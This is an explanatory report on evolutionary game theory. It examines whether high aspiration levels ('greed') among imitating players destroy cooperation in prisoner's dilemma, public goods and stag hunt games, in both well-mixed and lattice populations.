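# High aspirations, greed and the loss of cooperation in evolutionary games

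## What do aspiration, greed and imitation mean in these models?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members repeatedly play a game with one another. It began in the 1970s as a way to explain animal contests. Economists, sociologists and physicists now use it to work out when cooperation survives among players who would each earn more by not cooperating. The players need no foresight. Each has a strategy, and from time to time an update rule sets the probability that the player switches to another.

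In many of these models, the update rule includes an aspiration level, a payoff below which a player is dissatisfied and reconsiders their strategy. Greed usually means a high aspiration level. Whether greed destroys cooperation among players who imitate one another and leaves everyone worse off, as is commonly claimed, depends on the game, on who meets whom, and on what a dissatisfied player does next.

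### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left. The usual letters are R for the reward of mutual cooperation, T for the temptation to defect, S for the "sucker's payoff" and P for the punishment of mutual defection.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
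| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, those payoffs fall to 1 and 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0) create the same dilemma. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), add the usual second condition, 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), which ensures that mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total payoff.

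Work on lattices mostly uses a simplified version that goes back to Martin Nowak and Robert May, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where b is between 1 and 2 and measures how tempting defection is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012) use these payoffs in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* and argue that they still capture the dilemma. That seems fair for temptation, since a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours if at least one neighbour cooperates. But the payoffs leave out the harm of being exploited, because when P equals S, a player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

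The public goods game extends the dilemma to N players. Each may pay into a common pot, a factor r multiplies the total, and all N share the result equally, whether they paid or not:

payoff of player i = r × (sum of all contributions) / N − (contribution of player i)

A player who contributes one unit gets r/N of it back. When r is between 1 and N, contributing therefore lowers the player's own payoff but raises the group's total. For example, with four players, r = 2 and a contribution of 1, each player nets 1 if everyone contributes. If one player holds back, that player nets 1.5 and the other three net 0.5 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

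### How a population model runs

A simulation starts by assigning each player a strategy, often at random and with half the players on each strategy. Every player plays its games and adds up its payoffs. Some or all of the players then apply the update rule, and the next round begins. The modeller repeats this until the share of cooperators settles, and that long-run share is the main result. Liu and colleagues use lattices with 100 to 400 sites along each side and update all players at once. Szabó and Tőke update players one at a time and also have each player play a game against itself. Such choices can affect the results, though Liu and colleagues report that their findings also held when randomly chosen players updated one at a time.

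In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a spatial population, players sit on a lattice or network and interact only with their neighbours. Each player has four neighbours in Liu and colleagues' model and eight in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016). Modellers usually join the lattice's edges, top to bottom and left to right, so that no player sits at an edge or corner.

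This difference strongly affects cooperation. Kitts and colleagues treat it as well established that unconditional cooperators die out under arbitrary mixing but can survive if they mostly meet each other. A lattice makes this possible by letting cooperators form clusters. With four neighbours and b = 1.5, a cooperator inside a solid block of cooperators earns 4, while a defector with one neighbour in the block earns 1.5. But clusters don't guarantee survival, because a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.5, more than any cooperator can.

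### Imitation

Imitation means that a player may copy another player's strategy, and is more likely to do so if the other earned more. The commonest version, which Szabó and Tőke brought to the lattice dilemma, works in two steps. A player picks one neighbour at random as a model. It then adopts the model's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp(−(payoff of model − own payoff) / K))

This S-shaped curve is known as the Fermi function, after a formula of the same shape in physics. The constant K is the noise, which Szabó and Tőke added "to permit irrational choices". The larger K is, the larger the payoff gap needed to have the same effect on copying. Liu and colleagues use K = 0.1. At that value, a player copies a model with equal earnings half the time, a model 0.1 ahead about 73% of the time, and a model a full point ahead almost always. A player copies a model a full point behind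 less than once in ten thousand tries. If K is 1, a player copies a model a full point ahead only about 73% of the time. As K approaches zero, players always copy a model that is ahead and never one that is behind, while at very large K they copy about half the time regardless of earnings.

Many authors write the same formula with a multiplier in place of 1/K and call it the selection intensity. "Weak selection" in their papers corresponds to a very large K, where payoffs hardly affect who copies whom.

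This formula does not include satisfaction, so even a player who is doing very well draws a model each time its turn comes and may copy it. Imitation also cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays any more. Once the last cooperator has gone, a population of pure imitators stays at universal defection unless the modeller adds random mutations.

### Self-evaluation, and a mixture of the two

Self-evaluation does away with the model. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, keep the Fermi curve but put the player's own aspiration level, here A, where the other player's payoff used to stand:

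probability of switching = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω × (A − own payoff)))

Here ω is the selection intensity, and "switching" means changing to the other strategy, regardless of what others play or earn. With ω = 1, a player who earns 3 and aspires to 4 switches with a probability of 73%; with an aspiration of 2, the probability is 27%. If ω is very large, the rule becomes win-stay-lose-shift, in which satisfied players keep their strategy and dissatisfied ones always switch. A player needs to know only its own payoff. A lost strategy can come back, because in a population of dissatisfied defectors somebody will soon try cooperating.

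Papers use different terms for this contrast. *Individualised aspiration dynamics* (Wu and Zhou, 2018) distinguishes comparison-based processes from self-evaluation-based ones. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) calls them extrinsic and intrinsic, depending on whether players consider what others earn or a standard or prospective payoff of their own.

Liu and colleagues combine aspiration and imitation in a rule they name win-stay-lose-learn. A player whose payoff meets its aspiration keeps its strategy. A player who falls short picks a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability that depends on the neighbour's payoff, as given by the Fermi function. *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* (2020) also distinguishes imitation by dissatisfied players from pure self-evaluation and pure imitation. The claim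 about greed makes little sense for pure Fermi imitators, because they have no aspirations to set too high.

### Where the aspiration level comes from

The idea of an aspiration level is older than these models. In 1955 Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows all the options and can compute which is best. In Simon's alternative, now called satisficing, a person searches until an option is good enough, then stops. The aspiration level is what counts as good enough. Simon defined it as the boundary between the satisfactory and the unsatisfactory, as quoted in an introduction to a reprint of the paper, from Competition Policy International.

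Evolutionary game models keep the boundary but drop most of the search, since there are only two strategies to choose from. In the simplest versions A is one fixed number for the whole population. What it amounts to depends on where it falls among the payoffs. For a single game with the payoffs in the table above:

| Aspiration level | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|
| A between 0 and 1 | Everyone except a cooperator whose partner defects |
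| A between 1 and 3 | Both players after mutual cooperation, neither after mutual defection, and anyone who exploits a cooperator |
| A between 3 and 5 | Only a player who exploits a cooperator |
| A above 5 | Nobody, ever |

So "high" is not a matter of degree alone. Moving A from 2.5 to 2.9 changes nothing about who is satisfied, while moving it from 2.9 to 3.1 makes mutual cooperators discontented. (This holds for a sharp threshold. Under the smooth curve of Du and colleagues every increase in A raises the chance of switching a little.)

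On a lattice, each player adds up the payoffs from several games, so Liu and colleagues multiply A by the number of neighbours. With four neighbours and A = 0.6, a player needs a total of at least 2.4 to be satisfied. At A = 2 the threshold is 8, and nobody can be satisfied because the maximum total, 4b, is less than 8. All players then reconsider in every round, and win-stay-lose-learn becomes ordinary Fermi imitation.

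### Three meanings of greed

Du and colleagues describe the aspiration level as the benchmark for how "greedy" an individual is. This report uses "greed" in that sense unless a qualifier indicates another. Two other quantities have similar names.

In one sense, greed is a property of the game. Kitts and colleagues define greed as T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with one, and fear as P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. They state that these terms refer to payoff differences, not to feelings or thought processes. Payoff greed is 2 and fear is 1 in the table above; in the lattice version they are b − 1 and zero. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) classifies the classic dilemmas the same way. Chicken has only greed, Stag Hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma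 has both. One of the paper's examples also shows that payoff greed and aspiration can vary independently. It sets T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and gives the players an aspiration level of 2. The game has payoff greed, but its players are modest because mutual cooperation satisfies them.

Some models give players a preference about whom to copy. In the model by Kitts and colleagues, each player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. This can look like greed, and some lattice studies call a preference for copying high earners "aspiration", but the rule has no threshold. A player with a total of 30 will copy a neighbour with 31, and a player with 2 will keep its strategy if no neighbour has more.

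### The claim and its pedigree

On Liu and colleagues' lattice at A = 0.8, few players are satisfied and defection takes over. They write that this outcome confirms "the standard game theoretical result" that, in a society whose members imitate each other, individual greediness "may hinder the emergence of cooperation" and eventually harm every member. They equate greediness with too high an aspiration.

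Liu and colleagues cite no source for the label, either in the preprint or in the version published in *PLoS ONE* on 17 February 2012. The nearest support is in their introduction, where they cite nine papers on aspirations from 2002 to 2011 and remark that aspirations that are too high had been found to harm cooperation. Elsewhere they cite a 2011 paper by Carlos Roca and Dirk Helbing for the related point that cooperation does best when players are not too greedy.

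This is weak support for the word "standard", and even weaker support for a statement about imitators, because at least two of the nine papers concern players who do not imitate. Izquierdo and colleagues describe Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's learners as ignoring everything their counterparts choose and earn. In a 2008 model by Xiaojie Chen and Long Wang, who also co-wrote the win-stay-lose-learn paper, dissatisfied players switch to the opposite strategy. The label cannot refer to classical game theory either, because there a rational player defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma no matter what payoff would satisfy it. Liu and colleagues most likely meant a pattern from recent simulations, which their own simulations then reproduced.

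Whether everyone is harmed depends on the baseline. On the lattice, each player gets 0 under universal defection and 4 under universal cooperation, so everyone loses compared with full cooperation. This is not quite true compared with a mixed population, where a cooperator with four defecting neighbours already gets 0.

Liu and colleagues call this effect of greed intuitive, arguing that very high aspirations drive players to defect in order to reach their goals. But under their update rule, a dissatisfied player picks a neighbour at random and compares payoffs, and its aspiration level doesn't affect the comparison. The player never works out which strategy could meet its aspiration.

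## Why do imitators who are never satisfied end up defecting?

The aspiration level only determines who revises their strategy, and payoffs determine what a revising player does, so we can work out what happens to cooperation at every aspiration level in a large well-mixed population.

### The calculation for a well-mixed population

The derivation here is this report's own working. Let x be the share of cooperators. If everyone plays many others, cooperators average πC = xR + (1 − x)S and defectors average πD = xT + (1 − x)P. The gap between them is

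πD − πC = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

The two bracketed terms are payoff greed and payoff fear. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors earn more on average for any value of x.

Suppose each player gets one chance to revise per unit of time. A cooperator draws a defector as its model with probability 1 − x, so cooperators look at defectors at a rate of x(1 − x). Defectors look at cooperators at the same rate. Write F(z) for the Fermi probability of copying a model who is ahead by z. Then

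dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (gain − loss)

where the gain is F(πC − πD) if πD is below A and zero otherwise, and the loss is F(πD − πC) if πC is below A and zero otherwise. Since πD exceeds πC, there are only three cases.

| Aspiration level | Who revises | dx/dt |
|---|---|---|
| A ≤ πC | Nobody | 0 |
| πC < A ≤ πD | Cooperators only | −x(1 − x) F(πD − πC) |
| A > πD | Everyone | −x(1 − x) tanh((πD − πC) / 2K) |

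The hyperbolic tangent in the last row equals F(z) − F(−z), which is positive whenever z is positive. Cooperation never rises in any row, because that would require either defectors to be dissatisfied while cooperators are content or cooperators to earn more, and the payoffs rule out both. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) derived the same equation as the last row for ordinary Fermi imitation in a very large population, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*.

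This example uses the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and K = 1, with half the players cooperating. Cooperators average 1.5 and defectors average 3.

- At A = 1 everyone is satisfied and the rate of change is 0.
- At A = 2 only cooperators revise. They copy a defector who is 1.5 ahead 82% of the time, so the rate is −0.25 × 0.82, or about −0.20.
- At A = 4 cooperators leave just as fast, but defectors now revise too, and 18% of those who look at a cooperator copy it despite its lower payoff. This returns about 0.05, so the rate is about −0.16.

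The decline is therefore fastest at the middle level, so more greed does not always do more harm. Because of noise, dissatisfied defectors sometimes copy a cooperator by mistake, while satisfied ones never do. With K = 0.1, the value on Liu and colleagues' lattice, such mistakes almost vanish and both rates are −0.25. With K = 5, they are common, and the rates are −0.14 at the middle level and −0.04 at the high one.

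These rates change as cooperation falls, because everyone's payoff falls with it and more players become dissatisfied. The share of cooperators drops from a half to a quarter in about 1.4 units of time at A = 2 and 1.9 at A = 4. Below a quarter, defectors at A = 2 become dissatisfied too, so the population follows the same equation as at A = 4, and in both cases cooperation falls toward zero.

Low aspirations can preserve existing cooperation but can't create it, and even the freeze at A = 1 requires enough cooperators at the start. Cooperators average 3x, where x is their share of the population, so they are content only if x is at least A/3. A population that starts with 30% cooperators therefore slides to full defection even at A = 1. At A = 2, the starting share must be at least two thirds to prevent the slide, and above A = 3 no mixture freezes.

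In this example, everyone ends up worse off. The average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 for initial cooperators and from 3 to 1 for initial defectors. But if only 20% cooperate at the start, the cooperators average 0.6, so they gain when everyone ends up defecting and gets 1.

Two other models agree that the aspiration level matters less for the destination than for the route. Sawa and Zusai (2014), in *Evolutionary imitative dynamics with population-varying aspiration levels*, let imitators differ in their aspirations and found that, in the long run, a player's strategy becomes statistically independent of its aspiration level. The long-run results for identical imitators therefore still hold. *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* asks when a single cooperator is more likely to take over a large population of defectors than it would be by pure chance.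 Under weak selection the condition is

R + 2S − T − 2P + (defectors' aspiration − cooperators' aspiration) > 0

If everyone has the same aspiration, the last term is zero and the rest is negative in any prisoner's dilemma (−4 for the payoffs above). Raising everyone's aspiration by the same amount has no effect.

### If each payoff comes from a single match

The calculation used average payoffs, which is a strong assumption. A player who has played only one game may have been lucky or unlucky. A defector who earned 1 might therefore imitate a lucky cooperator who earned 3, and cooperation could possibly spread this way.

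Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, studied players who each play one random opponent and copy another player only if that player did better, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. In a very large population, luck averages out and the dynamics follow the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows if its average payoff is above the population's and shrinks if it is below. Defectors have the higher average payoff, so cooperation falls among these imitators. But Fontanari also showed that the replicator equation doesn't hold for curved rules such as the Fermi function, where a payoff difference of 4 counts for less than four times as much as a difference of 1, so average payoffs alone don't determine which strategy spreads.

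A different argument covers the Fermi rule with any aspiration level. If defectors earned the same as cooperators, R against a cooperator and S against a defector, the two strategies would differ only in name, and as many players would switch one way as the other. Defectors actually earn more, T instead of R and P instead of S. A higher payoff makes a defector more likely to be satisfied, less likely to copy a cooperator if it does revise, and more likely to be copied by cooperators. Each of these effects favours defection or changes nothing, so cooperation can't rise on balance, though individual defectors will sometimes switch to cooperation.

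The effect of the aspiration level on speed does change. The rates below are again for half the players cooperating and K = 1.

| A | Rate with average payoffs | Rate with one random match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 6 | −0.16 | −0.09 |

The population no longer freezes at A = 1, because a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 and is dissatisfied. Cooperation now declines most slowly at the middle level, A = 2. There, the players who revise are those who met a defector, whatever their own strategy, and the defectors among them earned only 1 and often copy a cooperator who got 3. The direction of change is therefore robust, but the ranking of aspiration levels by speed of decline depends on how many games a player plays before judging the result.

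### How far the result depends on the copying rule

Defectors prevail even if players never compare payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, describe a rule they call imitation driven by dissatisfaction. A player meets someone at random and copies them, whatever they earn, with a probability that rises with the player's own shortfall, M minus its payoff, where M is a constant above every payoff. Suppose a share x of players cooperate, and cooperators and defectors earn πC and πD. Defectors then become cooperators at a rate of x(1 − x)(M − πD), and cooperators become defectors at x(1 − x)(M − πC). The difference is x(1 − x)(πC − πD), which is the replicator equation, and M has cancelled out. M works like an aspiration that nobody reaches. Raising it makes people copy more often, but the increase is equal in both directions,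 so cooperation declines at the same speed.

A related model in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) draws each aspiration at random from an interval around the payoffs and has dissatisfied players copy a random member of the population. This also gives a replicator equation. The width of the interval affects how fast the population changes, but shifting the interval up or down does not, as long as it still contains the payoffs.

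A general theorem underlies these cases. Defection is strictly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the others do. Mertikopoulos and Viossat recount earlier work proving that standard imitation always eliminates a strategy that another strictly dominates. "Standard" here means that a player meets one other person at random and that the strategy with the higher payoff always has the higher growth rate per player.

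The paper's own contribution is to show that not all reasonable imitation is standard. If a player meets several others and then chooses whom to consider, the choice can favour rare strategies or common ones. If it favours rare ones and two strategies earn the same, the population settles at half and half under rules that don't compare two payoffs directly, such as the dissatisfaction rule above. If one of the two earns slightly less, it becomes less common but survives. A bias toward common strategies can also protect a dominated strategy, and the paper cites earlier work in which conformity allowed cooperation to survive in the prisoner's dilemma. The result that imitators end up defecting therefore assumes that players choose whom to consider without favouring rare or common strategies.

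Cooperators can also take over a small population by luck. Traulsen and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance of this and apply it to 20 players with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each of whom plays all the others and adds up the payoffs. If ten players cooperate at first, the chance is 11% at a selection intensity of 0.01, compared with 50% if payoffs had no effect. At an intensity of 0.1, it is below one in a billion. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) also treats full defection as the well-known outcome for imitators in populations without structure, unless noise is high. It contrasts them with players who switch strategies without imitating, among whom higher aspirations can raise cooperation.

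### Do greedy players defect to reach their goals?

In these models, dissatisfaction only makes imitators compare their payoffs with those of other players, and defectors have the higher payoff on average. No player chooses defection as a means to high goals, although that is the intuitive explanation for why greedy players defect.

This distinction arguably makes no difference at A = 2 in the example with average payoffs, since the player ends up defecting either way. Defectors earn 3 and meet the goal while cooperators earn 1.5 and miss it, so a player who planned ahead would make the same switch. The distinction matters at A = 4, where defectors still earn only 3 and miss the goal. At A = 6, no strategy can reach the goal, even against a population of cooperators. Yet cooperation declines at exactly the same rate at A = 4 and A = 6, and the decline takes players further from their goals,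 since a defector's average payoff drops from 3 to 1 along the way.

The best evidence against the goal-seeking account comes from a game in which a player could earn more by cooperating. In a public goods game with r larger than the number of players, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the contributor. Take four players, r = 6 and a contribution of 1. If two contribute, the pot is 12 and everyone receives 3, so contributors net 2 and the others net 3. A non-contributor who started contributing would raise the pot to 18 and net 3.5, so a player looking for a higher payoff should contribute. But a non-contributor who imitates only sees that contributors have 2 and non-contributors have 3, and keeps not contributing. If everyone imitates in this way, the group drifts toward 0 each, even though each player would net 5 if all four contributed.

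Foster and colleagues formalized this as a theorem about well-mixed imitators who decide by comparing current payoffs, with occasional random mutations that favour neither strategy. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population, the long-run average share of cooperators can't exceed one half. They prove this much as in the argument for single matches above, by comparing the game with one where everybody earns the same. In that game cooperators average exactly half by symmetry, and the defectors' advantage can only lower that share. They also computed long-run cooperation for groups of two to eight players, with r up to one and a half times the group size. Cooperation never exceeded one half, even where contributing was in each player's interest.

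With Fermi imitation, the value of r made no difference. Everyone gets the same share of the pot, so it cancels when two players compare payoffs, leaving only the cost of contributing. Making players more sensitive to payoffs reduced cooperation. The theorem doesn't include aspiration levels, so it applies to win-stay-lose-learn only when aspirations are too high for anyone to be satisfied. The goal-seeking account is meant to explain this same case, but players here respond to who is earning more, even when copying that player lowers their own payoff.

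### Very high aspirations restore ordinary imitation

Once A is above every possible payoff, win-stay-lose-learn is the same as ordinary imitation, and raising A further has no effect. Whether cooperation survives then depends on how it fares under ordinary imitation, which varies by game.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort two-strategy games by their outcome under the replicator equation. Fermi imitation with average payoffs moves in the same direction, so the classification carries over. In the prisoner's dilemma one strategy dominates. In the snowdrift game (T > R > S > P, the same ranking as Chicken) it is best to do the opposite of one's partner, and the two strategies coexist. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S) it is best to do the same as one's partner, and the population ends up all on one strategy or all on the other, depending on where it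 starts. The stable mixture in the first of these games and the tipping point in the second have the same formula:

x* = (S − P) / (T + S − R − P)

For a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the tipping point is 50% cooperators. Suppose 60% cooperate. Cooperators average 2.8 and defectors 2.6, so imitators who are never satisfied will drift toward full cooperation, where everyone earns 4. Low aspirations prevent this. At A = 2.5 both groups are content, and the population stays where it is, with an average payoff of about 2.7. At A = 2.7 only the defectors are dissatisfied, and cooperation at first grows faster than it would if everyone were dissatisfied. But the growth stops at 70% cooperators, where defectors average 2.7 and become content. The population reaches full cooperation only if A is at least 3. The effect of aspirations is the reverse of that in the earlier example because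 contentment preserves whatever mixture exists, good or bad, while under very high aspirations the outcome depends on payoff comparison.

Cooperation also depends on who can copy whom. On Liu and colleagues' lattice with A = 2 or more, cooperators survive only if the temptation b is below 1.05. In a well-mixed population they would die out at any b above 1, but on the lattice they can survive by forming clusters. The copying rule also matters more on networks. According to *When groups attract* (2026), many networks favour cooperation more if players preferentially copy a successful neighbour than if they pick a neighbour at random and compare payoffs.

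### Payoff greed and fear on a network

The simulations by Kitts and colleagues show most clearly how much the payoffs matter to players who are never content. The 2,500 players have no aspiration level, and each copies the highest earner among its eight neighbours if that neighbour earned more than it did. The researchers fixed R − P at 8 and varied payoff greed (T − R) and payoff fear (P − S) separately, in 51 steps each, from just above zero to 8. They started with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% cooperators and ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of about 13 million runs.

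In a well-mixed population, cooperation always dies out, because defectors' payoff advantage over cooperators is a weighted average of payoff greed and payoff fear and is therefore always positive. On the lattice, long-run cooperation ranged from nearly universal to almost none, and it fell in sudden drops. With 90% cooperators at the start, Kitts and colleagues found these drops where payoff greed passed critical values such as 1.14 and 4.8, whatever the level of payoff fear.

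These numbers come from comparing the payoffs of cooperators and defectors. With P = 0 and R = 8, a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate earns 8 × 8 = 64. A defector with seven cooperating neighbours earns 7 × (8 + payoff greed), which exceeds 64 once payoff greed is above 1.14. For a defector with only five cooperating neighbours, the threshold is 4.8. Above each threshold, defectors with that many cooperating neighbours earn more than any cooperator can, so they can convert the cooperators next to them. Payoff fear doesn't affect these thresholds because a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate never meets a defector.

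The largest drop depends on both payoff greed and payoff fear. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earns 40 − 3 × (payoff fear). The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 24 + 3 × (payoff greed). The two earnings are equal when payoff greed and payoff fear add up to 5.33. Below that total, defectors at the border copy the cooperators and cooperation spreads across the lattice, but above it, cooperation can't spread across a straight border.

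The effect of payoff greed therefore depends on the level of payoff fear, and vice versa. When payoff fear is low, raising payoff greed has little effect over the lower half of its range, and then cooperation falls steeply. When payoff fear is high, cooperation is already confined to enclaves, and it declines in steps as payoff greed rises. Payoff fear matters most when payoff greed is in the middle of its range. In some cases a worse dilemma produces slightly more cooperation, as happened when payoff fear was raised from near zero to about 3 with payoff greed near zero.

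Some changes in cooperation persist after the payoffs return to their earlier values. In one run with payoff greed at 3.4, cutting payoff fear from 2.0 to 1.9 lowered their sum from 5.4 to 5.3, and cooperation spread from small enclaves to most of the lattice. Raising payoff fear back to 2.0 didn't undo this. In another run, raising payoff greed from 4 to 6 destroyed many small clusters, and lowering it to 4 again didn't bring them back, because imitators can't copy cooperators who are no longer there.

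The sharp edges come partly from the rule, since a player who always copies the top earner reacts fully to a difference of 0.01, and partly from the regular grid. Kitts and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network of 2,400 large American corporations linked by shared directors, where firms have from 1 to 47 neighbours and update one at a time in random order. The steps became slopes, but the overall pattern remained, including the main drop that depends equally on payoff greed and payoff fear.

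## How does the aspiration level change cooperation on a lattice?

On a lattice, a player's payoff depends on a few neighbours, so a cooperator among cooperators can earn more than a defector among defectors. If the aspiration level lies between those two payoffs, the cooperator is content and keeps its strategy, while the defector is dissatisfied and looks for someone to copy. This can't happen in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, because defectors there earn more on average than cooperators.

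In the win-stay-lose-learn model of Liu and colleagues, each player has four neighbours. Under the simplified payoffs, a player with n cooperating neighbours earns n if it cooperates and nb if it defects. A player is satisfied if it earns at least 4A, where A is the aspiration level, and only dissatisfied players may imitate a neighbour.

### Cooperation from a half-and-half start

In the main simulations, half the players, scattered at random, cooperate at first. The table shows the long-run share of cooperators and how many cooperating neighbours each kind of player needs to be satisfied.

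| A | Total needed | A cooperator needs | A defector needs | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 if b < 1.6, otherwise 1 | About 0.7 for b up to 1.6, then low |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 3 if b < 1.2, otherwise 2 | Near 1 for b up to 1.2, then lower |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4, depending on b | Collapses even if b is barely above 1 |
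| 2 | 8 | Impossible | Impossible | Above zero only if b < 1.05 |

Cooperation is highest at an intermediate aspiration level. It collapses at A = 0.8, which Liu and colleagues describe as the harm done by greed. Later lattice models have found a similar peak. In *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026), for example, both participation and cooperation are highest at an intermediate aspiration level.

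Satisfaction and cooperation don't always go together. At A = 0.2, more than 90% of players are satisfied but fewer than half cooperate, because many defectors are satisfied with what they gain by exploiting cooperators. At A = 0.4, both satisfaction and cooperation are fairly high until b reaches 1.6, and then both drop. Liu and colleagues regard A = 0.6 with b between 1 and 1.2 as the best case, since most players cooperate and most are satisfied.

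The last row of the table, the baseline, is ordinary imitation, and it agrees with an earlier and more thorough study of players who always imitate. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) simulated square lattices with 400 to 2,000 sites along each side and found that cooperators survive only if b is slightly above 1. The limit depends on the noise, K. It is highest at K of about 0.32 and falls to 1 as K approaches zero or becomes very large. Liu and colleagues use a K of 0.1, which isn't the best value for cooperation among ordinary imitators, but no choice of K would bring the limit near the temptations of 1.2 or 1.6 that cooperators withstand at middling aspirations. Liu and colleagues report that their results held for other lattice sizes, but they don't report a similar check for K.

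### Why cooperation changes in jumps

A cooperator on this lattice can earn only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its satisfaction therefore changes only when 4A passes one of these numbers, at A = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Liu and colleagues found sudden changes in cooperation at the first three of these values, and another at A = 0, where players with no cooperating neighbours first become dissatisfied. They found no sudden change at A = 1 because hardly any cooperators remain at that level.

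Defectors can earn only 0, b, 2b, 3b or 4b. A defector with n cooperating neighbours becomes satisfied when nb reaches 4A, so the jumps along the other axis lie at

b = 4A / n

for any n that puts b between 1 and 2. For A = 0.4, n = 1 gives b = 1.6, and for A = 0.6, n = 2 gives b = 1.2. Both match the simulations. (A payoff equal to the aspiration counts as satisfactory, so strictly speaking a defector is already content at b = 1.6 itself. Liu and colleagues include that value in the cooperative range.)

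A defector can learn cooperation only from a cooperating neighbour, and even one such neighbour (n = 1) earns it b. If b is at least 4A, this payoff is enough to satisfy the defector, so it keeps defecting. Cooperators can still become defectors, so cooperation can fall but not rise. When A is 0.25 or below, this holds however small the temptation.

It also means that cooperation doesn't simply climb to a peak and then decline as players become greedier. Take b = 1.4, with half the players cooperating at first:

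- At A = 0.2, long-run cooperation is 0.47.
- At A = 0.3, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours, but a defector needs only one because 1.4 is more than 1.2. Cooperation can only fall, and the cooperators who remain must have had at least two cooperating neighbours from the start. In a random mixture, 11 in 16 cooperators do, so the final share is at most 0.34.
- At A = 0.4, a cooperator still needs two cooperating neighbours, but a defector with one now falls short, since it needs 1.6. Long-run cooperation is about 0.7.

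Between the second case and the third, players become greedier and cooperation at least doubles. Cooperators' payoffs are whole numbers, so raising 4A from 1.2 to 1.6 makes no additional cooperators dissatisfied, but it does make the defectors who were earning 1.4 dissatisfied. The effect of a higher aspiration level on cooperation therefore depends on whose payoffs it newly exceeds.

### A block of four cooperators

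The smallest group that can spread is a two-by-two block of cooperators in a population of defectors. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. Each of the eight defectors next to the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. All other players earn 0 and have only defectors to copy.

Let b = 1.2. At A = 0.4, a player needs a payoff of 1.6 to be satisfied. The cooperators earn 2 and keep their strategy, while the eight adjacent defectors earn 1.2 and reconsider theirs. Each of these defectors picks its cooperating neighbour a quarter of the time and then almost always copies it, because the cooperator's payoff is well above its own. On average, two of the eight defectors switch to cooperation in the first round.

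Many of these newcomers soon switch back, because a newcomer with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1, which is too little. But if both defectors along one side of the block switch in the same round, each has two cooperating neighbours, the other newcomer and a member of the block. Both then earn 2 and cooperate permanently. This happens on at least one side with a probability of about 23% per round. The original four keep cooperating in the meantime, since each always has two cooperating neighbours within the block. Liu and colleagues found that cooperators can take over most of the population from such a start.

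This kind of growth requires players to update simultaneously. If they took turns, the first new cooperator would give the defector beside it a second cooperating neighbour and a payoff of 2.4, which would satisfy that defector. Growth would then have to rely on slower routes, such as a defector copying a cooperator who earns less. It is therefore a little surprising that Liu and colleagues report results that are robust to the order of updating.

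At A = 0.6, a player needs a payoff of 2.4 to be satisfied, so the four cooperators, who earn 2, are dissatisfied too. This does little harm at first, since a cooperator earning 2 copies a defector earning 1.2 only about once in 3,000 comparisons. The block becomes vulnerable once a neighbouring defector switches to cooperation. The defector between that new cooperator and another member of the block then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.4. The block member beside this defector still earns 2, and if it compares payoffs with the defector, it switches to defection 98% of the time. At A = 0.4, the same cooperator would be satisfied with 2 and would not make the comparison. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lone block dies out whenever A is above 0.5.

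Two conditions together therefore allow cooperation to spread. Cooperators must form clusters in which they are satisfied, and the defectors beside them must be dissatisfied. If the cooperators at the edge of a cluster have n cooperating neighbours and the defectors facing them have m, both conditions hold when

mb < 4A ≤ n

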